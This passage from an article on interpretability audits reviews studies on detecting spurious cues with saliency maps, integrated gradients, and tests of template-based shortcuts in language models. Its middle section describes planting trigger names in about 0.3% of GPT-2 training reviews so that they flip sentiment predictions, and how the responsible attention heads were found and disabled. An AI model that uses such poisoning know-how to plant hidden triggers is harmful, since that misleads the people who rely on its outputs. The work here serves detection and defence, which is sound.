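| Integrated gradients on the review | 31.6% | 8.2 minutes |
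| Both combined | 47.0% | 10.1 minutes |

With nine participants, the gap between 31.6% and 47.0% is suggestive at best. The researchers had also told the students to look for specific words, an advantage that a real auditor may lack.

### Cues that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations can confirm a spurious correlation that someone already suspects but may not reveal an unsuspected one. They trained image classifiers on X-rays and photographs of dogs, and gave one class an artificial cue, which was either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

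They compared saliency maps with a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. One classifier estimated age from hand X-rays and relied on the tag. Its plain gradient maps of tagged images scored 0.65 against an ideal map showing only the tag. The maps for a classifier that did not use the tag still scored 0.56, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that the classifier relied on it. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blur.

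In one study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Saliency maps made them more cautious about classifiers with an artificial cue, but didn't lead them to reject the classifiers. The median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with the maps, whether or not the researchers had warned the participants about possible cues. The median fell to 2 only for people who had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

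Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown cues, and suggests more optimistically in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective".

Text audits have an advantage over image audits because an auditor can collect a word's scores across texts, whereas a pixel does not represent the same thing in every image. One test by Adebayo and colleagues also assumes that the auditor sees only inputs without the cue, but an auditor who scores thousands of texts from the training source will usually see some that contain it.

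Saliency has revealed unsuspected patterns in text. Clustering by saliency separated out the digits in film ratings and the "redirect talk:" template, with no prior information about either. Pezeshkpour and colleagues examined a classifier of hateful and offensive tweets. They knew from earlier research that such classifiers overrate the toxicity of African-American Vernacular English. They combined integrated-gradients scores over misclassified tweets and left out words from a hate-speech lexicon. The top tokens were the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&". Masking "the" flipped 12.7% of predictions for tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for masking a random token.

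These successes show that a word list can reveal a cue nobody was looking for, but none of the audits measured how many cues the lists missed. The objection is strongest for textual counterparts of the blurred background, such as length or style, which are properties of the whole text and don't correspond to any particular token. The false alarms are also a concern for text, which is another reason to compare a classifier's word list with lists from classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

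### How a name takes effect inside a classifier

A word cloud can show that a name matters, but not how the classifier processes it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 on two-sentence extracts from IMDB reviews. They inserted one actor's name into some of the positive training reviews and another's into some of the negative ones. These names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, but replacing the original actor's name in a test review with the one tied to the opposite label lowered accuracy by 33 points on average.

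To locate the effect, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a review with the shortcut name and again with a neutral name. They copied one component's internal results from the neutral run into the shortcut run and measured how much the output changed. The first layer and a few attention heads in the last layers mattered. An attention head is one of several sets of attention weights that a layer computes in parallel. They infer that the early layers attach features to the name, and that the late heads use these features to push the output towards a label.

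GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the judgement encoded in the vector at the name's position can't reflect anything later in the review. Switching off the heads reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with the original names by less than one point.

The researchers turned this finding into a saliency method that needs no gradients:

$$s_i = \sum_{h} A_{h,i}\, d_h(x_i)$$

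$A_{h,i}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to token $i$ when the model is about to output the label. Here $x_i$ is the token's vector just before that head's layer, and $d_h(x_i)$ is the effect that the head's output for that token would have on the difference between the two label logits. The sum covers only heads with a large effect. These scores and LIME separated shortcut names from neutral names better than integrated gradients did.

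A word cloud could have included the actors' names only if it used a suitable method and averaged each name's scores over the reviews that contain it. Even then, it would not have shown that the model evaluated the name before processing the rest of the review. The new scores can also mislead, because, as Eshuijs and colleagues warn, a model may gather the meaning of a whole sentence at its full stop. The full stop would then get a high score that mainly reflects the sentence's meaning.

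### Sentence structure tied to a subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a shortcut based on a sentence's template rather than on particular words. A template is a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. A language model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but is meaningless.

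OLMo-2, a family of open language models, was fine-tuned on sentences that link pairs such as Paris and France. Each type of relation, such as country or genre, had its own template. The table gives accuracy for the 13-billion-parameter version.

| Wording | Usual template | Template from another subject area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
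| Random words of the same type | 13% | 24% |

Changing the words to synonyms or even antonyms hardly affected accuracy, while changing the template more than halved it for the training wording. But accuracy was very low with random words, so the template alone was not enough, and the Paris example is not typical of this experiment.

Shaib and colleagues also propose a test for whether an existing model relies on words or on structure. A model that relies on words should fail with antonyms and random words, while one that relies on structure should still do well. They tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on classifying the sentiment of tweets. With familiar templates, it was right 85% of the time with synonyms, 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words. With unfamiliar templates, accuracy with synonyms fell to 48%. By their own rule, these results look at least as much like reliance on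 words as on structure. Some of the fall is also built into the comparison, because they counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell similarly, from 69% to 36%, but they call that result speculative because they don't know whether its training data included these templates.

A word cloud could show that a model relies on instruction words, but it would not show that a model relies on structure, because different words can fill the same template. Replacing salient words with their parts of speech would still lose their order. To test for this shortcut, an auditor has to keep the structure, change the words until the sentence no longer makes sense, and check whether the model still gives the same answer.
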